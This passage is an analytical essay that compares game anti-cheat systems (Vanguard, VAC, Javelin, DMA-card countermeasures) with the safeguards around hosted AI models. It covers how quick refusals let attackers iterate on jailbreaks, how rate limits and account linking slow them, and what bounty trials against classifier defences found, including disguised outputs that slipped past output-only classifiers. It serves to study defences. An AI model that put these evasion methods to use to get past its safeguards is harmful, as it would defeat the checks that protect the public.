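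In January 2025 Koskinas said that Riot would restore the points of every affected player, but Riot Games' *VALORANT Patch Notes 10.05* restricts refunds to losses in the previous week and in the current Act, one of the periods into which Riot divides the competitive year. Riot also caps refunds per Act at an undisclosed level, and players have to complete another competitive match to receive the points. After the launch, Sportskeeda reported, one player worried about cheaters whom Riot doesn't catch within a week. If a new cheat goes unrecognised for three weeks, its earliest victims get nothing back. Refunds therefore make short delays easier to justify than long ones, but they don't return the time that players spent on a spoiled match.

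Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. VAC bans are permanent, and players can't appeal or learn what triggered them, though Valve says it removes a ban automatically if an investigation finds it was wrong. Valve once wrongly banned about 12,000 Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 players because Steam had updated some of the game's files while the game was running. It reversed those bans. In 2023 a feature of AMD's graphics software caused false bans in Counter-Strike 2. Valve reversed another small group of mistaken bans in December 2025. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reported that another wave a month later hit players who said they had done nothing wrong, including a designer of a map that Valve had just added to the game.

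In League of Legends, Riot puts its rate of false bans below 0.01%, with the affected accounts suspended for less than 72 hours on average. This rate counts only bans for something other than cheating in the game and leaves out people whose accounts a cheater had stolen. Stolen accounts are a much more common reason for reversing a ban. In Valorant, Riot eventually reverses 4% of cheating bans because the account had been stolen. Neither figure includes innocent players who couldn't convince Riot.

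### A refusal as a test result

Most AI models give attackers the instant feedback that Riot tries to withhold. Someone who sends a prohibited request learns within seconds whether the wording worked. A refusal carries almost no penalty, and the attacker can usually try again immediately from the same account. The automated rewording that got some blocked prompts working again depends on these quick answers.

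The time a search takes is

search time = number of trials ÷ trials running at once × wait for each result

Suppose an attacker needs 3,000 trials to find a working jailbreak and each answer takes ten seconds. The last three rows of the table assume that the only sign of failure is an account ban five days later, so every trial needs its own account.

| How the attacker learns the result | Trials at once | Search time | Accounts lost |
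|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after ten seconds | 1 | 8 hours 20 minutes | None, if refusals have no penalty |
| Answer after ten seconds | 20 | 25 minutes | None, if refusals have no penalty |
| Ban after five days | 1 | 41 years | Almost 3,000 |
| Ban after five days | 100 | 150 days | Almost 3,000 |
| Ban after five days | 3,000 | 5 days | Almost 3,000 |

The short time in the last row assumes that the attacker sends all 3,000 prompts at once. This gives up most of the advantage of a search, because the attacker can't use the first results to improve later prompts and so may need many more trials.

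However, a provider can't simply replace refusals with delayed bans. In a game, a wallhack lets a player see through walls from the first minute, and the player is unsure only whether the company has noticed. A jailbreaker doesn't know whether the model will give a useful answer or whether the provider will notice and close the account. A delayed ban hides only whether the provider has noticed. To hide whether the jailbreak worked, the provider would have to answer the request or pretend to.

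Pretending means giving a vague or wrong answer that looks like real help. Attackers would then have to check the answer, which is difficult for someone trying to make a weapon without expert knowledge. Checking computer code is much easier because they can run it. They could also include questions whose answers they already know, or compare answers from several models. But a nurse whose question about a dangerous dose triggered the safeguard by mistake might act on a false answer. After an honest refusal, she would at least know to look elsewhere. Some providers might instead pass a risky request to a more restricted model.

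A provider can also reveal less when it does refuse. If attackers can tell which layer stopped a request (the model itself, a classifier on the prompt or a classifier on the answer), they can target that layer next. Using the same refusal message for all three partly hides which one acted, although the time before the refusal may still reveal it. Attackers still learn from every refusal that the prompt failed.

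### Watching accounts instead of single prompts

Providers can respond to an attacker's whole series of attempts, even though they can't hide the result of each one. Their records include the failed attempts, whereas a cheat developer can do much of the early work offline, where the game company can't see it. After a conversation ends, a provider can review it with slower and more expensive classifiers, have people check the worst cases, and close accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports on accounts they closed for misuse. The user doesn't see this review and can't easily tell which conversation led to the ban.

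Riot's two measures would also work for jailbreaks. Time-to-action would be the number of prohibited answers an account receives before the provider closes it. To estimate time-to-detection, the provider could run each newly trained classifier over stored conversations and look for the earliest use of the jailbreak. This would miss conversations the provider had deleted, and those of business customers whose contracts don't allow it to keep any. An attacker who develops a jailbreak on an open-weight model before trying it on a hosted one also leaves the provider no record of how it was developed.

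Limiting repeated attempts brings back some of the delay that instant refusals remove. Suppose a provider suspends an account for the rest of the day after ten refusals. Almost all of the 3,000 trials in the example end in a refusal, so the search takes about 300 days with one account and about three days with 100. If the provider recognises that the 100 accounts belong to the same attacker and applies a single limit to all of them, the search takes about 300 days again.

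Providers can link accounts through payment details, devices, network addresses or nearly identical prompts. Valve does a simple version of this by banning every account that shared the cheater's phone number at the time of the offence. Similar prompts are weaker evidence, because hundreds of strangers may have copied the same jailbreak from Reddit. Linking also works badly with stolen accounts, because the payment details belong to someone else.

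A limit on refusals would hardly affect most honest users. Someone who sends 200 ordinary prompts a day, with 0.5% refused by mistake, sees about one refusal a day. But mistaken refusals aren't spread evenly. A toxicologist or a security tester who sends the same number might have 10% refused, or 20 a day, and would reach the limit by noon. A provider could raise the limit for people who can show why they ask such questions, but that would give attackers a particular reason to steal those people's accounts.

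### An answer cannot be rolled back

The main objection to copying the game companies' patience is that a provider can't take back an answer once someone has read it, whereas Riot can refund rating points. If a provider lets a known jailbreak keep working for a week to find out who uses it, some of those users may get what they wanted on the first day and not care about a later ban.

How much this matters depends on how many answers the attacker needs. A group that writes scam messages or keeps adapting malicious code may need help every day for months, so losing its accounts after a week is a setback. The provider can use that week to find the group's other accounts, much as Valve waits to catch more of a cheat's users. But people could lose money to the scams in the meantime, so even here the provider should keep the wait short.

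Even one complete answer to a request for help with biological weapons may be too dangerous to allow, so the provider should block such requests immediately, even though the attacker learns from the block. It can still delay its decision about the account and withhold how it recognised the attempt. The attacker then knows that a prompt failed, but not whether the provider has linked it to earlier attempts or is about to close the account. The block itself reveals little more than a refusal would.

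### What secrecy costs users and researchers

Honest users need more information than a provider would want to give an attacker. A user who isn't told that a safeguard made an answer worse may trust that answer instead of rephrasing the question, complaining or using another source. A company that relies on a model for its daily work could also be banned over a mistake and, like the players in Valve's January wave, have no way to find out why.

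One compromise is to tell users that a safeguard acted and the general kind of content it covers, but not which words triggered it or how close the request came to the limit. This gives attackers little beyond what they learn from a refusal. Closing an account is more serious, so users should also be able to appeal to a human reviewer, who can correct a mistake without explaining the detection. Attackers will also file appeals, as banned cheaters do when they tell Riot that someone stole their account.

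Hiding detections also makes defences harder for outside researchers to measure. Collins and colleagues allowed two matches for a game to react to their test code. That was long enough to see an immediate block but not a ban that comes days later, so games that delay their bans may have better defences than the test showed. Similarly, a researcher who tests jailbreaks on a hosted model can count refusals but not silent flags or later reviews. Silent changes to answers would be worse, because the researcher might record a deliberately weakened answer as a successful jailbreak, or attribute to the model a mistake that the safeguard introduced.

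The number of refusals alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a provider catches misuse, and users have to trust the provider about the safeguards they can't see. A provider could give approved researchers accounts exempt from automatic bans and a delayed record of which safeguards acted on their requests. The researchers could then check the hidden safeguards without revealing to others what triggers them. The provider would still choose the researchers, and a researcher who depends on its permission may be slower to publish a result it dislikes.

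## Moving the defence into the kernel and the hardware

A company can delay or hide its response to a cheat only if its software can detect the cheat. On a PC, detection depends largely on privileges, because a program with more access to the machine can hide from one with less. Cheat developers and game companies have therefore both kept moving to where they have more control, from the game itself to the kernel, then to the computer's startup process, and now to the hardware.

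### From the game into the kernel

Many early cheats changed the memory of the running game, and the client sent the changed values to the server. Koskinas wrote in June 2026 that game companies have made most of these cheats obsolete. Servers now calculate the state of the match themselves and reject impossible actions, and checks inside the game look for foreign code and altered files. But the checks inside the game run with the privileges of an ordinary program, so they rely on Windows for information about what else is on the machine.

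Cheat developers responded by moving their cheats into the kernel, where a cheat can intercept such a request and remove itself from the answer. Windows normally accepts kernel code only if an identified company has signed it. Some cheat developers use a stolen identity to buy a signing certificate for about $600 a year, but anti-cheat software can then recognise every cheat signed with it. Others exploit flaws in legitimate manufacturers' drivers, the programs that let Windows operate hardware. Hundreds of flawed drivers exist, and Microsoft can't block them all without disabling devices that people still use.

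Game companies followed with drivers of their own. An anti-cheat driver can keep other programs out of the game's memory and look for cheats with the same level of privilege as the cheats themselves. But if it starts only when the game does, a cheater can load a flawed driver earlier, use it to put a cheat in place and unload it again, leaving little to find. Riot calls this the "Who loads first?" problem.

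### Starting with Windows

Riot's solution was to make Vanguard's driver start with Windows. The driver checks other drivers against a list stored on the computer and blocks the ones that cheaters use. When the player opens a game, Riot checks that Vanguard is still running. If the player turned it off, or it shut down because the system was no longer secure, the player has to restart the computer before playing, because Riot can't know what happened while it was off.

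As mirageofpenguins explained in 2024, Vanguard blocks drivers with known flaws and drivers made for cheating. It also blocks some old drivers whose certificates lack a timestamp, because cheat developers have stolen many such certificates.

Cheats far outnumber the ways into the kernel, and blocking one way in stops every cheat that depends on it. This has become more important as people use AI coding tools to write cheats. Koskinas reports that Riot now finds more distinct cheats than ever, many of them used by only one person. Writing a signature for each would take a lot of work to catch very few cheaters, but most of these cheats still need one of the known ways in.

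By June 2026, cheats that load code into the game, the oldest type, accounted for less than about 10% of the matches with a cheater in Riot's PC games. Kernel cheats were still the most common type because the main alternatives usually need extra hardware. Vanguard had therefore nearly eliminated the oldest type and made kernel cheating harder without stopping it.

Some cheaters moved even earlier, to bootkits, which alter Windows while it is loading, before any anti-cheat driver can start. A bootkit costs about $300 and gives a stranger complete control of the buyer's computer. Some buyers also leave their machine unable to start, and the seller has to spend time helping them. Other cheaters went back to Windows 10, which lacks some of the functions Vanguard uses to inspect drivers.

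Bootkits are more popular in League of Legends than in Valorant. Valorant, unlike League of Legends, requires players on Windows 11 to turn on Secure Boot, which checks that nobody has altered the software that starts Windows. Both games use the Vanguard anti-cheat, so the difference is fairly good evidence that the requirement keeps bootkits out, although the two games attract different cheats.

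### League of Legends before and after

Riot published its first results in August 2024, about three months after it brought Vanguard to League of Legends. It was finding a scripter in about one of every 200 ranked games, and the rate had fallen below 1% for the first time in nearly four years. Riot had banned more than 175,000 accounts for cheating. Bot play had fallen from more than a million hours a day to fewer than 5,000.

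According to mirageofpenguins, the bots disappeared because Vanguard resists running on virtual machines, the simulated computers that bot farms use, and because the game's servers reject Windows players without Vanguard. Some bots still reached the starting area but did not move from it. Riot then deleted 3.5 million unsold bot accounts, which left fewer for banned scripters to buy.

Riot chose these measures, collected the data and published the results, so outsiders can't check them. The scripting rate also includes only the scripters Riot detects, so if a new cheat evades Vanguard, its users keep playing but aren't counted. But a better detection system should also find cheaters that the old one missed, which would raise the measured rate. Nobody outside Riot can tell which effect was larger.

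The fall in bot play is more convincing. Riot tells bots from scripters mainly by how badly the bots play and how slowly the game runs on their machines, a method that doesn't depend on recognising a particular program. A change of more than two hundredfold is too large to be explained by a seasonal dip or a small change in definition. The fall came when the servers began requiring something that most bots didn't have.

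However, the 2024 results cover only three months, little longer than the roughly 85 days scripts took to return after Riot encrypted the client in 2018. The 2026 rate of about 0.7% for League of Legends and Valorant together suggests that the improvement lasted, but Riot did not report the two games separately. There was also no comparison group. Introducing Vanguard in a few regions first, and measuring cheating the same way everywhere, would have helped separate its effect from other changes to the game.

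Some independent evidence supports Riot's account. On the sellers' status pages that Collins and colleagues tracked, cheats for Valorant were offline more often than those for any other game, even though sellers have an incentive to exaggerate how well their cheats work.

### Worse cheats and dearer cheats

Many of the cheaters who remained in League of Legends switched to programs that read the screen instead of the game's memory. mirageofpenguins considered these programs much less effective. On the nine characters most popular with scripters, cheating raised a player's chance of winning slightly less than before, though changes to the characters may partly explain this. Other cheaters ran the Mac version of the game in virtual machines because it did not yet require Vanguard. Two developers spent three months adapting their scripts to the Mac version while Riot prepared an anti-cheat system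 for Macs.

Displaced Valorant cheaters turned to different methods in different regions. Koskinas reported in January 2025 that cheaters in Brazil had turned to pixelbots, the screen-reading programs behind that winter's spike. Those in North America had moved to DMA cheats, which cost more than $1,000 for a full setup. Europeans were again using kernel cheats with stolen or fraudulent certificates, which Riot found easy to detect.

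He did not explain why the regions differ. Income is one likely reason, because $1,000 is a much larger share of a typical wage in Brazil than in the United States. Local communities probably matter too, since cheaters recommend products to one another.

Displacement can still help the defender if the new method is worse or costs more. A pixelbot can aim at an opponent on the screen, but it can't reveal one behind a wall. A DMA cheat can, but the buyer needs special hardware and usually a second computer. Cheaters in Brazil settled for pixelbots, while those in North America paid more for DMA cheats. The move to pixelbots helps other players less than it might seem, because a few hits are enough to kill in Valorant, and even a program that only pulls the trigger at the right moment gives a large advantage.

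People whose jailbreaks stop working on a leading hosted model may similarly move to an open-weight one. The move reduces the harm they can do only if the open-weight model is worse at the task they want it for. An attacker who finds one just as good loses little more than the time it takes to switch.

### The round over DMA devices

A DMA device is a card that plugs into the gaming computer, reads its memory directly and sends the data to a second computer, which works out where the opponents are. Since the cheat itself runs on the second computer, scanning the first for cheat software finds nothing. Games have to rely on protections built into the machine:

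- The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) controls which parts of memory a plugged-in device can read. With its help, Vanguard can make the game's memory unreadable to the card.
- The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores keys where Windows and other software can't read them. It can also prove which software the computer has loaded, and it gives each machine an identity that is hard to change.
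- Secure Boot protects the other two by checking the software that starts Windows.

In 2025, Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot discovered that some motherboards reported the IOMMU's protection as active when they had failed to turn it on early in start-up. A card could use that gap to insert code before Windows or Vanguard was ready. Riot's team worked with the manufacturers and security agencies, who notified ASRock, Asus, Gigabyte and MSI in August. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) made the flaw public on 17 December and advised users to install the manufacturers' updates.

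Gigabyte rated the flaw as medium in severity, partly because an attacker needs physical access to the computer. That requirement makes an office or a bank harder to attack, but it doesn't stop a cheater, who owns the computer and is willing to open the case and insert the card.

Riot then began requiring some Valorant players to install the update before they could play. It chose accounts and machines that behaved suspiciously or had settings like those of known cheaters. Al-Sharifi wrote that closing the gap neutralised an entire class of cheats. But DMA cheating continued, and over the next five months some owners kept their cards working by making them look like storage drives.

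On 19 May 2026, an X user reported that a Vanguard update had blocked most of these disguised devices. According to the post, a blocked device stayed unusable until the player reinstalled Windows, even if they had removed Vanguard. Two days later, Riot posted its joke about the "$6k paperweight". *Riot Games Updates Vanguard to Fight DMA Cheats* (Taran, 2026) relayed a further accusation that Vanguard was corrupting the devices' firmware, which might be illegal. PC Gamer noted that Riot had not disputed the claims at first, but saw no sign that Riot had altered any hardware.

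Riot then denied damaging anything. Boukneter (2026) reported in *Riot responds to cheating claims about Vanguard blocking DMA devices* that, according to Riot, Vanguard enforces the IOMMU's protection on accounts it has identified as using DMA cheats. If a DMA device keeps trying to read protected memory, the computer may become unstable. Turning the IOMMU off may make the device work again, but its owner then can't use it in Riot's games.

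Riot's explanation is more likely. Even according to the original complaint, reinstalling Windows fixed the problem, and reinstalling Windows would not repair a damaged card. Koskinas also wrote in June that Riot had been imposing the same restriction on high-ranked DMA cheaters for a year. But Riot caused much of the confusion by joking about destroyed hardware before explaining what the update did.

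The $6,000 is therefore the most an owner could lose, because the card may still work in other games and may have resale value. Its expected life matters more than the price alone. Without resale value, a $6,000 device costs $500 a month if it works for a year, and $2,000 a month if Riot blocks it after three months. Each successful block also makes the next buyer less confident about how long a new device will last.

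### A year of figures from Battlefield 6

EA required Secure Boot for Battlefield 6, which it released in October 2025 with its own kernel anti-cheat, Javelin. During the public test before launch, the share of PC players with Secure Boot turned on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%, and the share of matches free of cheaters rose from 93.1% to nearly 98%. EA was also adjusting its detections at the time, so the improvement can't be attributed to Secure Boot alone. Community manager EA_Leeuw said Secure Boot "isn't a silver bullet" but makes other detections more effective.

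EA's monthly *Battlefield 6* updates (2026) track the "match infection rate", the estimated percentage of matches that at least one cheater spoiled. The table gives selected values, including later ones from *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026) and *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026).

| Date | Rate | Circumstances |
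|---|---|---|
| First week, October 2025 | About 2% | Secure Boot required |
| 31 December 2025 | 3.09%, later revised to 2.28% | End of the holidays |
| 15 February 2026 | 5.01% | Peak for the month |
| 1 April | 2.39% | Start of another rise |
| 11 May | 5.61% | Day before EA released new detections |
| 19 May | 3.14% | One week after the release |
| 30 June | 6.59% | EA warning players about stricter TPM checks |
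| 31 July | 4.76% | New definition of the rate |
| 25 August | 2.89% | Three days before the stricter checks |
| 30 September | 3.41% | One month after the checks began |

The rate is an estimate that EA keeps revising as more information arrives. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* reports that players asked how EA could count cheaters it hadn't caught. EA bases the estimate partly on reports from other players. In August 2026, EA said that these reports had made the rate too high because people kept reporting honest but very skilled players, especially those who fought from vehicles. It now leaves out players who are repeatedly reported but pass manual checks and trigger no other warning, so rates from before and after this change are not directly comparable.

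The drop in May is clear despite these problems. EA had saved up new detections and released them together when ranked play began on 12 May, and within a week the rate fell by more than two fifths. Most cheat developers then switched to faking compliance with the TPM requirement. By the end of the month the rate was back above 5%.

They could do this because EA had relaxed the check for honest players whose motherboards had TPMs that didn't work properly. Only about 1.24% of active accounts relied on this exception, and EA said most of those were using it to cheat. An AI provider that relaxes its safeguards for doctors or security researchers could have the same problem if attackers can fake the credentials.

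EA closed the gap on 28 August, after working with manufacturers and warning players for weeks. The rate had already reached its monthly low three days earlier and was slightly higher in September, so the checks produced no visible further drop. However, cheaters may have left during the warning period or moved to other methods before the deadline. EA said detections it added during the season had helped keep the rate stable.

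Other figures in the updates are less useful. EA blocked 168,568 attempts to cheat or tamper with the game in April and 439,945 in September, but the rise could come from more cheating, better blocking or both. In September EA was tracking 111 cheat products, sellers and communities, and counted 107 as disrupted. EA counts anything from a broken feature to a complete shutdown as disruption, so the figure is weak evidence of whether customers could still cheat.

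A bigger match is more likely to include at least one cheater, so EA's 3.41% and Riot's 0.7% don't mean that Battlefield has five times as many cheaters. If every Battlefield match had 64 players and cheaters joined at random, 3.41% would mean about one cheater per 1,850 players. In Riot's ten-player matches, 0.7% would mean about one per 1,420. The companies also count differently, since EA includes suspects it can't yet ban.

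### What honest players give up

All players have to install the software, including the great majority who never cheat. Alangari and Alharbi find that kernel anti-cheat is the most effective defence against cheats that inject code or run in the kernel, but needs privileges like those of a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the system. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (2024) makes the same comparison. Kernel access doesn't prove that a company spies on players, but they can't easily check whether it does.

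When Riot introduced Vanguard, players objected that it ran even when they weren't playing. According to PC Gamer's *Valorant cheating 'at an all-time low'*, Riot responded by making Vanguard more visible and easier to turn off. PC Gamer's *We have not confirmed any instance of Vanguard bricking anyone's hardware* reported that, during the League of Legends release, Riot said Vanguard does not capture the whole screen but does take images of the game in some suspicious cases.

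These defences also cause practical problems. Vanguard may block the driver for an old keyboard whose manufacturer no longer exists to provide a new one. Other programs slowed the game down by trying to read its memory. League of Legends players could lose their connection to Vanguard and get thrown out of a match if their computer went to sleep or they logged in on a second one. Turning on the TPM in the firmware settings could leave computers with some older installations of Windows unable to start.

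A fault in a kernel driver can also crash the whole machine. Riot limits this risk by keeping Vanguard's driver simple and offline, and by leaving it off if its previous start failed. EA traced a rise in crashes in 2026 to a conflict between its anti-cheat, certain processors and a test version of Windows.

Some people can't play at all. About 1.5% of Battlefield 6 players on PC were unable to turn on Secure Boot in the weeks after launch. Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer that costs at least $1,049, can't run Battlefield, Valorant or Call of Duty because of their kernel anti-cheat (Homola, 2026, *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil*). Homola argues that game companies have built a wall around Windows, to Microsoft's benefit. According to Gerke's *Windows verliert Alleinstellungsmerkmal*, EA is now looking into anti-cheat for Linux.

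Players with disabilities may depend on devices or programs that change how a controller works, and cheaters use some of the same products. EA bans several of these products but allows the adaptive controllers sold by Microsoft and Sony. Morales (2026) reports in *Buying used CPUs can expose users to existing bans from anti-cheat engines* that buyers of used processors can inherit a previous owner's hardware ban, with no way to check before they pay.

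Newer hardware has reduced one of these drawbacks. Windows can now keep a record in the TPM of every driver loaded since start-up, which software can add to but not rewrite. Vanguard can read this record when the game opens, so it no longer has to run from start-up. This option requires a recent version of Windows 11 and several security settings. When Koskinas announced it in June 2026, about 35% of players already met the requirements and only about 3% lacked the necessary hardware.

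Both companies also try to apply their strictest requirements to as few players as possible. Riot requires particular security features from suspicious accounts, and EA is considering extra checks only for suspicious players, ranked matches or tournaments. This spares most honest players, but those whose machines resemble a cheater's still have to prove they are not cheating.

### Dearer and rarer, but still there

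Cheating continued after each of these steps. The evidence that it became rarer is strongest for bots in League of Legends, fairly good for scripts, and weak for Battlefield 6, where the rate has moved up and down for a year without a lasting fall. It is easier to see that cheating became harder and more expensive. Cheaters who want to read the game's memory now have to defeat the kernel's defences, hand their computer to a stranger, or buy a device that an update may make useless to them. The most committed still pay, and Koskinas says some spend thousands of dollars.

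The change also lasted longer than one from an ordinary patch, because a requirement such as Secure Boot still applies to every later cheat. The main condition is that attackers can't easily fake compliance, as EA's exception for faulty TPMs shows.

Hosted models already run on the provider's machines, so they need no equivalent of Vanguard. But providers can copy the decision to guard something that many different attacks have in common. Cheats often need a way into the kernel, while jailbreaks need the model to produce a harmful answer, however the attacker disguised the request.

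## Classifiers around the model

A classifier that reads a model's answers can catch a jailbreak even if nobody has seen the prompt before. Anthropic has built several generations of these classifiers and reported how long people spent attacking them. Those hours give a rough measure of how much work it takes to find a jailbreak.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first generation in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic built it in four steps.

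1. The team wrote a constitution, which lists in plain language what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for both lists.
3. Other software translated and reworded these examples or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model invented new attacks. The team also added ordinary, harmless conversations.
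4. The team used all this to train two classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers.

After the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set limit. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

A signature requires a copy of the cheat, but a constitution only describes the information to protect, so a provider can train a classifier on a new danger before anyone has tried to extract that information. To cover another kind of weapon, the provider adds rules and generates new examples.

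### The first trial

Anthropic tested the classifiers by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points. It invited 405 of 800 applicants to a bounty programme, and about 183 took an active part. Each had to find a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with one that the model under attack had given without safeguards, and the answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail.

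The participants knew how the system worked. Most could also revise their attack once after learning which answers had counted, which is more help than a real attacker would get. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. One report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak relied on a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

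However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers. The team then trained a less strict version covering chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but nobody had designed those attempts to beat this version. The participants in the human trial never attacked it either, so the trial result and the low refusal rate come from two different systems.

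Sharma and colleagues also estimated what partial success is worth to an attacker. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed a 60% chance for each step of a dangerous process. The chance of detailed answers for every step is then

0.6^*N*

where *N* is the number of steps. For ten steps, that is about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that an attacker who fails at one can't try another jailbreak or find the answer in a textbook. A persistent attacker would do better than 0.6%, but it is still a good illustration of why universal jailbreaks matter so much more than narrow ones.

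### Reading the question and the answer together

People did break the first design when they attacked a more usable version of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all the target questions, which by then numbered eight, in half the detail an unguarded model would give. The finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

One weakness was that the output classifier checked only the answer. If an attacker got the model to disguise what it wrote, the answer could look harmless without the prompt. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. Participants found only one universal jailbreak against it, which took 100 hours.

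The disguises also made the model less useful. Two of these attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. A safeguard can reduce the value of a jailbreak without stopping it, much as Vanguard pushed some cheaters towards programs that can aim but can't see through walls. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

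### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers. To bring this down, Anthropic put a cheap check in front of it:

cost of checking = cost of the first check + share passed on × cost of the second check

The first classifier only passes suspicious exchanges to the second and refuses nothing itself, so it can raise many false alarms without bothering users. In the first two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take about 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43.

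The next version replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's internal activity:

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is a long list of numbers describing the model's activity at one point in the text, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes *a* to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. In training, the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

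The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the total in the formula to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. The system combines the probe's score with the classifier's in nearly equal parts for the exchanges the probe passes on. The two tend to make different mistakes, so an attacker has to fool both at once.

Anthropic ran a bounty trial on each version. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions.

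| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing, first row = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

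The newest system clearly uses much less computing than the separate classifiers. If those classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, as the 2025 version did, the newest system would add less than 1%.

The gain in strength is less certain. At the rate in the first row, we would expect 198,000 attempts to produce between three and four high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The protected models also differed, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between trials. The zero for the two classifiers in sequence applies only to the bounty trial. Outside it, experts using automated tools and a lot of effort did find universal jailbreaks for that system.

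The old design, with its limits set differently, already refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new design did not produce most of the fall from the 0.38% of early 2025. The new design refused 0.05%, or about one request in 2,000, in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on 1 January 2026.

The trials support two estimates of how long a jailbreak takes. The person who found the one high-risk jailbreak in the last row needed 30 hours, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. An attacker deciding whether to start doesn't know whether they will be the one who succeeds, so the time they should expect to spend is closer to the larger figure, unless they are much more skilled than the average participant.

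Other companies use similar arrangements. OpenAI's biology filter first checks whether a conversation is about biology, and runs a classifier that uses more compute only if it is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses probes as a first line of defence for language models and traces the general idea to a 2001 object-recognition method that quickly discarded the parts of an image that clearly contained nothing of interest.

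### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it changed what happens after a classifier flags a request. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the most dangerous ones. Fable 5 also hands over attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. Users get a notice each time.

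Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive. A student with a harmless question about viruses gets a good answer from a slightly weaker model instead of a refusal. This allowed Anthropic to block far more requests than it otherwise could have. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the classifiers also block. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches material in this margin, and the attacker has to get much further to reach anything dangerous.

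Rerouting an attacker to a second model works only as long as that model is too weak to help. The attacker also learns immediately that the attempt failed, as they would from a refusal.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the remaining share, under 5%, includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. This share can't be compared with the earlier 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover many more subjects.

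An average over all sessions also doesn't show which users the classifiers affect most. At launch, they blocked almost every biology question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions, retrained the classifier, and by August had cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

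Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, which led to the government order that took the model offline in June. Anthropic trained a stricter cybersecurity classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, so the bypass probably gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

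Anthropic later published a draft scale that rates such cases by how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak gets the lowest rating if existing tools can do the same thing, whatever its other scores. The same document lists what the cybersecurity classifiers cover, and cheating in games is outside their scope.

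Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. Another partner sent it harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them wrapped in one of 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 helped with none. This is strong evidence that copied jailbreaks no longer work on it, but it is weak evidence about new ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. At the end of June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found one.

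### Hours of expert work

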